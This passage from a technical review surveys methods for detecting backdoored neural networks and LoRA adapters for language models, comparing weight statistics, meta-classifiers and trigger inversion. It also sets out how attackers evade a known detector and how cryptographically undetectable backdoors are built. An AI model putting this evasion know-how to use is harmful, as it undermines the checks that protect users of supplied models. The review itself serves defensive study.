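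*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that metanetworks with purpose-built equivariant layers work only for networks of one width and depth. Graph metanetworks are more flexible, and some are unaffected by rescaling neurons as well as reordering them. However, Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that they tend to be slow and use a lot of memory.

### SRI's results on TrojAI models

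The SRI team tested its raw-weight classifier on TrojAI's December 2022 round of PDF malware detectors, which have only a few small layers. The table compares its AUC with those of two other permutation-invariant classifiers from the same team. One is the histogram classifier, and the other reads similar histograms of the weight gradients on a set of triggered inputs. A gradient describes how a small change to each weight would alter the network's loss on an input, so it contains information about the network's behaviour near that input. A dash means Reese and colleagues give no result.

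| Round | Histograms of weights | Raw weights | Histograms of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | – | 0.90 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | – | 0.51 |

On the malware detectors, features learned from the raw weights worked better than histograms. But histograms were a weak baseline, and the learned features still did much worse than the ICSI team's weight statistics, which apparently scored 0.99 on the same models.

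The gradient results depend on triggered inputs, which a defender does not normally have. In describing the method, Reese and colleagues do not specify where these inputs came from. They suggest that the method may have failed on object detection because the inputs did not activate any trigger. Inputs containing the attacker's real trigger would have activated it, so these inputs probably contained triggers estimated by the detector, perhaps through trigger inversion.

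If so, the score of 0.91 belongs to a system that first searches for a trigger and then examines how the network responds to what it finds. The score does not show that gradients are better than raw weights for reading the same information, because the gradient classifier also had information from the search. It is also weak evidence about learned features, since that classifier used histograms too. If the inputs did contain real triggers, few defenders could repeat the test. On the image classifiers, the linear method of Huster and colleagues did better without any triggered inputs.

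For the object detectors, the SRI team switched to counting how often the model labelled objects of one class as another on each triggered input. They gave these counts to a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or classes, and the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Because the counts describe the model's behaviour, this result is better evidence for query features than for weight features. Even so, the ICSI weight statistics did almost as well on what appears to be the same round, with an AUC of 0.75.

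The SRI team could not test the raw-weight classifier on larger models because it needed too much memory. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights take up only 40 MB at four bytes per weight, but processing them required more than the 24 GB on a graphics card. The classifier computes many features for every weight. With the example settings in SRI's code, the first step of each layer produces 128 numbers per weight, or about 5 GB for these ten matrices, and training has to keep several such sets in memory at once.

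### Thousands of examples and reordered copies

A classifier trained on more labelled models did much better on raw weights. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the parameters of about 4,000 clean and backdoored convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The trained classifier was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, and had some success with other kinds of trigger.

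MNTD had about the same number of shadow models for each task, and its AUCs on CIFAR-10 were 0.92 and 0.95. Accuracy and AUC measure different things, and the two teams tested different networks, so these figures do not show that reading weights works better than querying. The accuracy achieved from raw weights does weaken the claim that a deep classifier cannot learn to find backdoors in them. Most TrojAI rounds supplied a few hundred labelled models or fewer, so many defenders may not have enough models to reproduce a result that took about 4,000.

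A defender can partly make up for a shortage of models by training on reordered copies. Atkinson measured how much this helps on a task unrelated to backdoors:

1. Atkinson took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and reset its last 400,000 weights.
2. Atkinson retrained it to distinguish one randomly chosen class from the other 999, and repeated this to produce 60,000 networks.
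3. A transformer with 400 million parameters then had to identify the chosen class from the retrained weights.

The transformer had no built-in way to ignore the order of the units. The correct class was among its ten best guesses for 47% of new networks, against 1% by chance. The 47% rose to 86.2% after Atkinson added reordered copies of the networks to the training set. The transformer kept improving up to 400 copies per network.

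The transformer had still not fully learned how the networks worked. Atkinson also moved units without moving all their connections to match, which scrambles a network's behaviour but keeps the same set of weights in each layer. The transformer did worse on these networks, and worse again as Atkinson scrambled more layers. But it remained well above chance with one layer scrambled, so it had apparently relied partly on the overall distribution of the weights. A backdoor detector could do the same and miss a backdoor if the attacker keeps those distributions normal.

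Atkinson trained a transformer to tell which of two simple text patterns a network of about 5,000 parameters had learned. The transformer needed even more examples to do well, over 100,000 networks.

### Graph networks on backdoored models

*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) uses a graph network to detect backdoors in image classifiers. The network reads the classifier's final layer as a graph, and some versions add the first convolutional layer. Besides the raw weights, it uses statistics of each node's connections, such as their mean, minimum, maximum and a small histogram.

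The table shows the best test accuracy in each collection. Vartak and colleagues tried several sets of node features and chose among them by test accuracy, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

| Networks | Number of networks | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, trigger in a fixed place | 800 | 98.4% |
| Digits, trigger in random places | 800 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in a fixed place | 300 | 99.7% |
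| CIFAR-10, trigger in random places | 300 | 99.9% |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet | 433 | 87.6% |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet | 319 | 84.1% |
| TrojAI round 1, both | 752 | 85.4% |

The first four collections are easier than TrojAI because every backdoor in them uses the same small square to make the network mislabel one class as another. TrojAI's triggers vary in shape, size and colour, and its networks are much deeper.

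Vartak and colleagues tested whether the order of units mattered by swapping 1,000 randomly chosen pairs in each digit classifier. Detection accuracy was 94.4% on the reordered networks, compared with 98.1% for the best final-layer detector on the unaltered ones. The gap may come from the different node features the two detectors used. Reordering probably did not cause it, because a graph network gives a reordered copy of that layer the same score. Some versions that add a convolutional layer do depend on order, since they link its filters in a chain that follows their stored positions.

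In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) compare layer statistics with graph networks on the same backdoored models. They trained 200 backdoored ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks. BadNets uses a patch as its trigger, Blended mixes a faint pattern into the image, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

They tested two kinds of graph metanetwork. The flat kind passes messages only between individual units. The hierarchical kind does this first, then merges each layer into a single node and passes messages between layers. Each kind had a standard version and one with a graph transformer, which uses attention to combine information from across the graph. The table shows the AUC.

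| Classifier | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat graph network | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Flat graph transformer | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| Hierarchical graph network | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical, with graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A classifier needs more than indifference to the order of hidden units to work. The flat networks ignore that order, yet they did no better than guessing on two of the attacks. On the Blended attack, the standard flat network flagged every model as backdoored, although about nine in ten of the test models were clean.

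Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that, with so few examples, the layer statistics overfitted less. Consistent with this, the flat network reached an average AUC of 0.959 when they trained it to recognise all three attacks at once, with three times as many backdoored models. It may have been able to represent the distinction but unable to learn it from 200 backdoored models.

The almost perfect scores for layer statistics also suggest that these backdoors were easy to find. The backdoored models differed broadly from the clean ones. If the two groups had different training settings, for example, a detector could have detected those settings instead of the backdoor. Even so, the flat networks missed a difference that simple statistics could detect.

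### Whether deep classifiers still need separate features

In principle, a deep classifier can learn directly from a network's parameters without a separate feature-extraction step, and one did so after training on about 4,000 labelled networks. With only a few hundred, a classifier usually needs to summarise each layer early on, but it can learn how to do this.

The hierarchical network makes feature extraction part of the classifier, so training can adjust it to the task. When the network merges a layer into one node, it computes statistics such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation of learned features. Without message passing, and with fixed statistics in place of the learned features, it would be an ordinary classifier of layer statistics.

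Learned summaries are not always better than fixed ones. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also ranked ResNet18 models by test accuracy and by robustness to corrupted images. The table shows Kendall's τ after training on 10% of the training models and on all of them. The hierarchical network here is a version that needs less compute and has three levels (units, layers and blocks of layers).

| Classifier | Accuracy, 10% | Accuracy, all | Corrupted images, 10% | Corrupted images, all |
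|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Flat graph network | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| Hierarchical network | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.868 |

The two graph networks performed about equally on both tasks when trained on all the models in the training set. With 10% of those models, the hierarchical network was far better at predicting accuracy, but layer statistics were slightly better at predicting performance on corrupted images. A defender with few labelled models cannot assume that a purpose-built architecture will beat simple statistics, and has reason to try both.

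Summarising layers early also makes larger models manageable. A vision transformer with about 21 million parameters becomes a graph with 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could fit only one round of message passing on this graph into the memory of a 64 GB graphics card. Merging reduces the graph to 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further rounds need almost no extra memory or computation. The hierarchical network has handled models of up to 86 million parameters, but they acknowledge that it needs further work for models with billions. For detectors that examine adapters for language models, *Z-PEFT* (2026) similarly favours compact features and describes the full weights as too large an input for efficient training on many datasets.

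## Detection when the suspect model differs from the training models

The attacker chooses the suspect model's trigger, architecture and training, so these may differ from those of the defender's shadow models. Most of the high detection scores reported come from suspects that resembled the shadow models in all three. Weight-based and query-based detectors can both fail when the resemblance is weaker. MNTD worked well on new triggers but was sensitive to how long a model had been trained. A detector that gives each weight its own coefficient usually cannot process a model with a new architecture.

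### MNTD on new triggers, data and architectures

Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on shadow models whose triggers were either small squares, at most 5 × 5 pixels, or patterns that covered the whole image. They tested it on models with five trigger shapes that were not used in training, all of which change many more pixels than the squares do. The table shows the AUC.

| Trigger shape | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
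|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Corners | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Diagonal | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Heart | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These scores are about as high as the 1.00 and 0.92 for familiar patches. MNTD also detected backdoors that shift every class to the next one, although each backdoor planted in its shadow models had a single target class.

Two further tests used attacks that do not alter the original training data. In a parameter attack, the attacker has a trained model but not its training data, so they reconstruct usable inputs from the model and retrain it on them. In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until the buyer fine-tunes the model for a particular task. MNTD's AUC for the parameter attack was 1.00 on digits and 0.99 on photographs. For the latent attack, it was 0.99 on digits and 0.93 on photographs. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector based on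 trigger inversion, did no better than guessing on the parameter attack with digits and had an AUC of 0.53 with photographs.

The defender may also lack the kind of data the suspect model was trained on. Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on a different set of handwritten digits, and on ten Tiny-ImageNet classes that they picked by hand to match CIFAR-10's. On digits, the AUC barely fell and was still 0.99 for patches and 1.00 for blended triggers. On photographs, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers.

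The test on unfamiliar architectures used classifiers that distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers trained MNTD on 64 shadow models from each of five architectures, then tested it on 16 clean and 16 backdoored models from a sixth. They did this six times, leaving a different architecture out of the training each time.

| Architecture left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.82 |
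| ResNet-50 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.86 |
| MobileNet | 0.88 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 |

With so few test models, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.07, which is too imprecise to rank the six architectures reliably. Four of the six also form two pairs of similar architectures. The detector tested on ResNet-18 had been trained on ResNet-50, and the two DenseNets differ mainly in depth. Even so, all six scores are well above chance, and MNTD needed no change to its design.

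### Later tests with much lower scores

In a later comparison, MNTD did little better than guessing. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven detectors, including two versions of its own method, TRODO, on image classifiers from five datasets. On backdoors with a single target class, MNTD's accuracy ranged from 54.4% to 65.2% and averaged 58.1%.

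These tests differed from the original ones in several ways. The classifiers were ResNet18s, which are much larger than the small convolutional networks on which MNTD had done best. The backdoors came from eight attacks, some of which do not fit the formula MNTD uses to plant its practice backdoors. That formula puts one fixed pattern in one fixed place, whereas WaNet warps the image and two of the other attacks make a different trigger for every image. Mirzaei and colleagues used the public code for the earlier detectors but do not describe MNTD's shadow models, so the cause could be the attacks, the architecture or a mismatch in training.

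The two papers also used different measures, AUC and accuracy. A detector with a high AUC can still misclassify half of the models if its cut-off is badly chosen.

On backdoors that shift every class, MNTD's accuracy averaged 23.8%. Half of the test models were clean, so labeling every model clean would have scored 50%. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1%, although Mirzaei and colleagues had set it to a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, it should have reached about 47% even if it missed every backdoored model. Either these detectors rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones, or the figures measure something other than ordinary accuracy.

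Despite the low scores, the models' behaviour did contain evidence of backdoors. TRODO takes images unlike the training data, adjusts them slightly to raise the model's confidence, and checks how far the confidence rises. It was right about 90.7% of the models with a single target class. But it needs the suspect's parameters to adjust the images for each model, so this result does not show that fixed queries to a black box would work. TRODO did worse on TrojAI's September 2022 image-classification round, where its accuracy was 61.3%, while the linear weight method of Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99 and a cross-entropy of 0.10.

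### How long the suspect has trained

In an earlier study, *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) offer a more specific explanation for MNTD's trouble. They reran MNTD from its published code and varied the training of the suspect models.

The published code set the cut-off at the median score of the test models, which a defender with a single suspect cannot know. Qiu and colleagues first replaced it with the median score of the training models, and accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%. For one digit detector, the training median was −4.69 and the test median was about 16, so the new cut-off marked nearly every suspect as backdoored. The scores still ranked the models well, but a defender would need some trusted models similar to the suspect to set the cut-off.

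They then changed how long the clean suspects trained. In the original setup, every suspect made four passes through its data. When the clean CIFAR-10 suspects made eight passes and the backdoored ones still made four, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to about 0.5. Smaller training batches or more data for the clean models had a similar effect, as did training the backdoored models less.

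The original settings suggest why. Each shadow model made 100 passes through 2% of the data, and each suspect made four passes through 50% of it. With 100 images per batch, both come to 1,000 training steps for a clean CIFAR-10 model:

100 × 1,000 / 100 = 4 × 25,000 / 100 = 1,000

MNTD adds poisoned copies to the clean data instead of replacing images, so a backdoored model gets 5% to 50% more training steps than a clean one over the same number of passes through the data. A meta-classifier could score well partly by recognising the better-trained models. Qiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the scores, which rose as models neared the end of training.

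This cue would carry over to new trigger shapes, because Xu and colleagues trained those models by the same recipe. Some of MNTD's success on unfamiliar triggers may therefore reflect a familiar training procedure, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Clean models trained for eight passes were trained longer than any backdoored model, so a detector that measured only training would have ranked them as more suspicious than the backdoored ones, with an AUC well below 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that MNTD was also responding to the backdoors and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

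In a final test, Qiu and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 until they stopped improving, as a real supplier would. MNTD's AUC was 0.43, which with 40 models is not clearly different from guessing. It fell to 0.13 when the clean networks trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones. The VGG11 networks differed from the shadow models in both architecture and amount of training. The shadow models also all shared one small architecture, whereas the dog-and-cat detectors had learned from five. The test therefore shows that MNTD can fail on well-trained models with a new architecture, but not whether the architecture or the training caused the failure.

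A defender could vary how long the shadow models train, so that training length no longer predicts the label. This would take more computing time, since MNTD saves time by stopping its shadow models early. When Yang and colleagues retested MNTD on accurate CIFAR-10 networks of familiar architectures, it scored about 0.7, which suggests that varying the training length would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

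### Weights and unfamiliar triggers

Huster and colleagues ran a small test of whether a weight-based detector can recognise a new trigger. They split their Fashion-MNIST networks into two groups, each with half of the clean networks. One group also had all the networks backdoored with a checkerboard trigger, and the other had all those backdoored with a watermark. The two triggers differ considerably. The checkerboard makes a small total change to the image, while the watermark changes no single pixel by much. They trained the detector on one group and tested it on the other.

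| Network | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the detector transferred well in three of the four cases and fairly well in the fourth. The two backdoors must therefore alter the distribution of weights in similar ways. We can learn little about new triggers from the unsorted scores, because these networks started from random weights and the unsorted detector did very poorly on them even with a trigger it was trained on.

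Only the trigger changed in this experiment. Both groups had the same kinds of architectures, data and clean networks, and presumably the same kind of training. As with MNTD, a detector could succeed here by recognising some general effect of training on poisoned data, and that effect might be absent if a supplier trained the network differently.

### Why weight-based detectors need a familiar architecture

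The linear method gives one coefficient to each selected position in the list of weights. A coefficient for the 500th weight of the third layer has no meaning in a network whose third layer has only 200 weights or serves a different function. Huster and colleagues therefore train a separate detector for each architecture. They treat two models as having the same architecture if their layers have the same types and connections and their tensors have the same sizes, with a few exceptions, such as a final layer whose size depends on the number of classes. They leave those tensors out.

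When each architecture needs its own detector, each detector gets only part of the training data. In TrojAI's ninth round, each had only about 23 models to learn from. If the suspect model has an architecture the defender has never seen, the defender has no detector for it and must train new shadow models of that architecture or find another method.

Sorted lists of weights from different architectures still have different lengths. A defender could reduce each list to a fixed number of percentiles, but a spread of weights that is normal in one architecture may be unusual in another. Graph networks can take models with different architectures as input. Vartak and colleagues trained one on ResNets and DenseNets together, but they tested it on the same two families.

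MNTD can compare a ResNet with a MobileNet, provided that their outputs refer to the same classes.

### TrojAI's round 13

Huster and colleagues report that the training and test models in Round 13, an object-detection round, came from different distributions and had different triggers. The seven versions of their detector had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. The main version had an AUC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14. Assigning every model a probability of 0.5 would give a much lower cross-entropy, 0.69, so the detector was often confident and wrong.

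The change between the training and test models is the most likely cause of the lower score. Object detection alone does not explain it, because the same method reached 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10. Nor does the number of labelled models, which was 121 for three architectures. The method scored 0.97 in round 15 with 120 labelled models, also for three architectures.

Only one entry in round 13 had an AUC above 0.8. It used a form of trigger inversion and reached 0.93, with a cross-entropy of 0.28. Because trigger inversion runs a new search on each suspect model, it depends less on the suspect resembling earlier examples. The method works on a model's behaviour, so its result is some evidence for examining behaviour when the models are unfamiliar. But the result is not evidence that MNTD's fixed queries would have worked, because trigger inversion fits its inputs to each suspect.

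Some weight-based methods did better than the linear one. The ICSI team's statistics, which summarise whole layers, scored 0.75 on what appears to be the same round. Perhaps such summaries change less from one group of models to another than 1,000 individually chosen weights do, but the two methods also differ in other ways that may explain the result.

### Large models and spare capacity

According to the spare-capacity argument, weight-based detection gets harder as a model grows relative to its task. A large network trained on an easy task may have units that it hardly uses, and a backdoor could occupy them while leaving the rest of the network almost unchanged. If the task already uses the whole network, the backdoor has to alter units that do other work, so more of the weights have to change.

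A larger network can also make a backdoor harder to detect because the backdoor's weights make up a smaller share of the total. In the small stop-sign network, the ordinary unit has incoming weights [2, 0] and the backdoor unit has [0, 3], so the backdoor unit accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the layer's squared weights. If the layer had 1,000 ordinary units, the backdoor unit would account for only 9/4,009, or about 0.2%, even if all the ordinary units were in use, and it would barely change the layer's statistics. A detector that examines individual weights could still find the backdoor unit if it were in the same position in every network.

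In round 9, Huster and colleagues found some support for this argument. They added released test models to their training sets, and their detector did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa in question answering, the hardest task. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole programme that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex architectures. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

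The evidence has several confounders:

- **Number of examples.** Round 9 still left fewer than 100 training models for each detector, and the later rounds on large language models supplied about a dozen. A larger model gives the detector more weights to choose from, so it needs more examples to avoid chance patterns.
- **Differences between architectures.** Electra, DistilBERT and RoBERTa differ in how their makers pretrained them as well as in size.
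- **Type of backdoor.** TrojAI changed its tasks and triggers from round to round while the models grew.

Comparisons among image classifiers give mixed results. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used the same ResNet18 architecture for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a harder task with ten times as many classes. The unsorted linear detector scored 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, as the spare-capacity argument predicts. With sorted weights, it scored 1.0 on both. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, the sorted detector did best on MobileNet, a compact architecture, but the unsorted one did slightly better on ResNet. Any effect of capacity is therefore hard to separate from the choice of features.

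Trigger inversion can also work poorly on large models. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures and two datasets, with one clean and one backdoored model for each combination. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. In the deepest networks, the patterns it recovered looked more like the target class than the trigger.

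A more decisive experiment would vary the width of one architecture while holding the task, the trigger and the number of training models fixed. If spare capacity matters, detection should get harder as the network widens and easier as the task becomes more demanding. Huster and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that an organisation could avoid models much larger than the task requires, leaving less spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor.

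### Attackers who know the detector

Xu and colleagues also considered an attacker who, unlike those discussed so far, tries to evade the particular detector in use. This attacker has MNTD's tuned queries and its meta-classifier's parameters, and trains a backdoored model that the meta-classifier would classify as clean. The attacker always evaded detection, with a negligible loss in the model's accuracy and the backdoor's success rate.

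Keeping the detector secret would prevent this attack, but it may leak. Xu and colleagues therefore designed MNTD-robust, a version that gives the meta-classifier new random parameters for each detection task, or for each batch of models, and then tunes only the queries. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still doesn't know which detector will examine the model. In the tests, the attacker prepared against their own random detector, and the defender used a different one.

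| Task | Trigger | AUC, ordinary attacker | AUC, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Patch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Digits | Blended | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Photographs | Patch | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | Blended | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity use | A few hours | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use | Blended | 1.00 | 0.89 |
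| Film reviews | Phrase | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The AUC against the informed attacker averages 0.89, so a model that fools one random detector often fails to fool another. These results cover only one kind of informed attacker, and a more thorough one might do better. The experiments also use the training conditions that Qiu and colleagues criticised.

TRODO also held up moderately well when Mirzaei and colleagues tested it against two attackers who trained models specifically to defeat it. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.3% in the worse case on backdoors with a single target class, and from 87.5% to 75.9% on backdoors that shift every class.

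There is less direct evidence about weight-based detectors. The organisers of the 2022 challenge designed their backdoored networks to resemble clean ones, and the sorted linear detector still scored between 0.87 and 1.0 on them. But the organisers had not designed the networks to evade that detector in particular, and Huster and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew its coefficients. A fixed linear rule seems easy for such an attacker to evade, and Fields and colleagues showed that an informed attacker can hide the final-layer signature they look for.

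A backdoor can also change the weights very little. Qiu and colleagues made backdoored networks in which every weight was within 0.01 of its value in a clean network, and the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time. ABS, a detector that stimulates individual units and checks for unusual effects, gave these networks almost the same scores as clean ones. When the reference model is available, small changes alone might not defeat the linear method. It rescales the changes in each layer before examining them, so their pattern would matter more than their size.

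### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to change any decision by slightly altering the application, while leaving the bank unable to tell that the classifier is unusual.

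A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This definition limits the AUC of any efficient detector. If the share of backdoored models that a detector flags exceeds the share of honestly trained models it flags by at most δ at every threshold, its AUC is at most 0.5 + δ. For an undetectable backdoor, δ becomes negligible as the security parameter increases (this parameter works like the length of a cryptographic key).

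The first theorem concerns black-box detection. It assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, called one-way functions, and much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce, to an ordinary classifier. The backdoor activates when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so neither MNTD's ten queries nor any other feasible number would detect this backdoor.

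Trigger inversion would also fail, even with the parameters, because finding a trigger would amount to forging a signature. A defender who reads the model might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, but they think an attacker sometimes could.

The second theorem covers white-box detection, which includes every weight-based method. It applies to random Fourier features, a technique that fixes the weights of a network's single hidden layer at random values and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure faithfully on the agreed data but replaces the random values with others that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient algorithm can detect the substitution, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers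 believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which relies on the difficulty of finding a faint sparse pattern in random data.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features; a ReLU variant with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard (for the ReLU variant, finding a sparse pattern) |
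| What the attacker changes | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| What the defender may examine | Answers to queries | Everything, including weights and training data |

These theorems rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor, whether it reads weights or sends queries. Many of the backdoors in TrojAI and in MNTD's tests can still be detected, as the high scores on those models show. Most attackers in those tests poisoned the training data, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues alter the model or its random numbers. They suspect that poisoning is detectable, because it tends to leave statistical traces that existing defences can find.

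The white-box construction also differs greatly from an ordinary deep network, where training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent. They do prove that the signature-based backdoor can survive such training, because any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

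Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise reason to treat poisoning separately. Suppose that the attacker's secret rule, which decides whether an input contains a trigger, affects training only through the labels of a set S of examples. Let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B report whether its backdoor activates on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

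is itself a way of learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn from the same source, could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, poisoning cannot install it either.

Kaneko tested backdoors in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers defined on lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples learned the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. The models largely memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both the attacker's models and the defender stayed at about 50%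 accuracy.

This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident. In the detection task the defender has none, so a poisoned model can go undetected even if its trigger rule would be easy to learn from such examples.

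## Both methods on adapters for language models

Many people adapt a language model to a task by downloading an adapter, a small file of weight changes, and adding it to a public model. Adapters suit weight-based detection because they contain only the changes, and several detectors have used these changes to separate backdoored adapters from clean ones almost perfectly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested detection from weights and from prompts on the same adapters. The weight statistic that worked on one base model failed on two others, while the prompt test worked on all three with the same threshold.

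### What an adapter file contains

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The small stop-sign network could get its backdoor from an adapter. Suppose a supplier publishes a clean version whose incoming weights have rows [2, 0] and [0, 0]. An attacker then releases a rank-1 adapter in which B is the column [0, 1] and A is the row [0, 3]. The product BA has rows [0, 0] and [0, 3], and adding it to the clean weights gives the backdoored network.

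An adapter with B = [0, 3] and A = [0, 1] has the same product, so two files with different numbers can have the same effect. At higher ranks, there are even more ways to change A and B without changing their product, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r matrix M. This is a problem for a classifier that reads A and B separately, much as the arbitrary order of hidden units is. Detectors avoid it by working with the product.

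The product has no ordering problem, because its rows and columns refer to units of the base model, which are in the same order for every adapter made for that model. An attacker cannot reorder the base model's units in advance, because that model is a separate public file that users can check. Swapping two rows of a matrix is a change of rank 1, so an attacker who tried to reorder the units through a rank-16 adapter could make only about 16 swaps among thousands.

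### Twenty statistics per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that never runs the model. It reads the changes to one layer's four attention projections (query, key, value and output), the matrices that control how a language model combines information from different words. For each matrix, it computes five statistics:

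- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is each value's share of the sum
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A simple rule that links a trigger to a response might need only one direction in the weight change. The largest singular value would then be much larger than the others, and the entropy would be low. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 give a largest share of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.56, while 2 and 2 give 0.5 and 0.69. Calculating these measures takes little compute, because a rank-16 change has at most 16 non-zero singular values, which the detector can obtain from a 16 × 16 matrix.

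The twenty numbers go into a logistic regression, with a separate detector for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean adapters, covering eight datasets from mathematics to coding, and 100 backdoored ones. They then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters that were not used for calibration. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

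No single statistic did as well. The table shows the AUC of each statistic on its own, averaged over the four matrices, using whichever direction worked better.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

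The test also used only two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and both appeared in the calibration set as well as the test set. No attacker tried to evade the detector. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, so scanning them with such a detector would raise thousands of false alarms.

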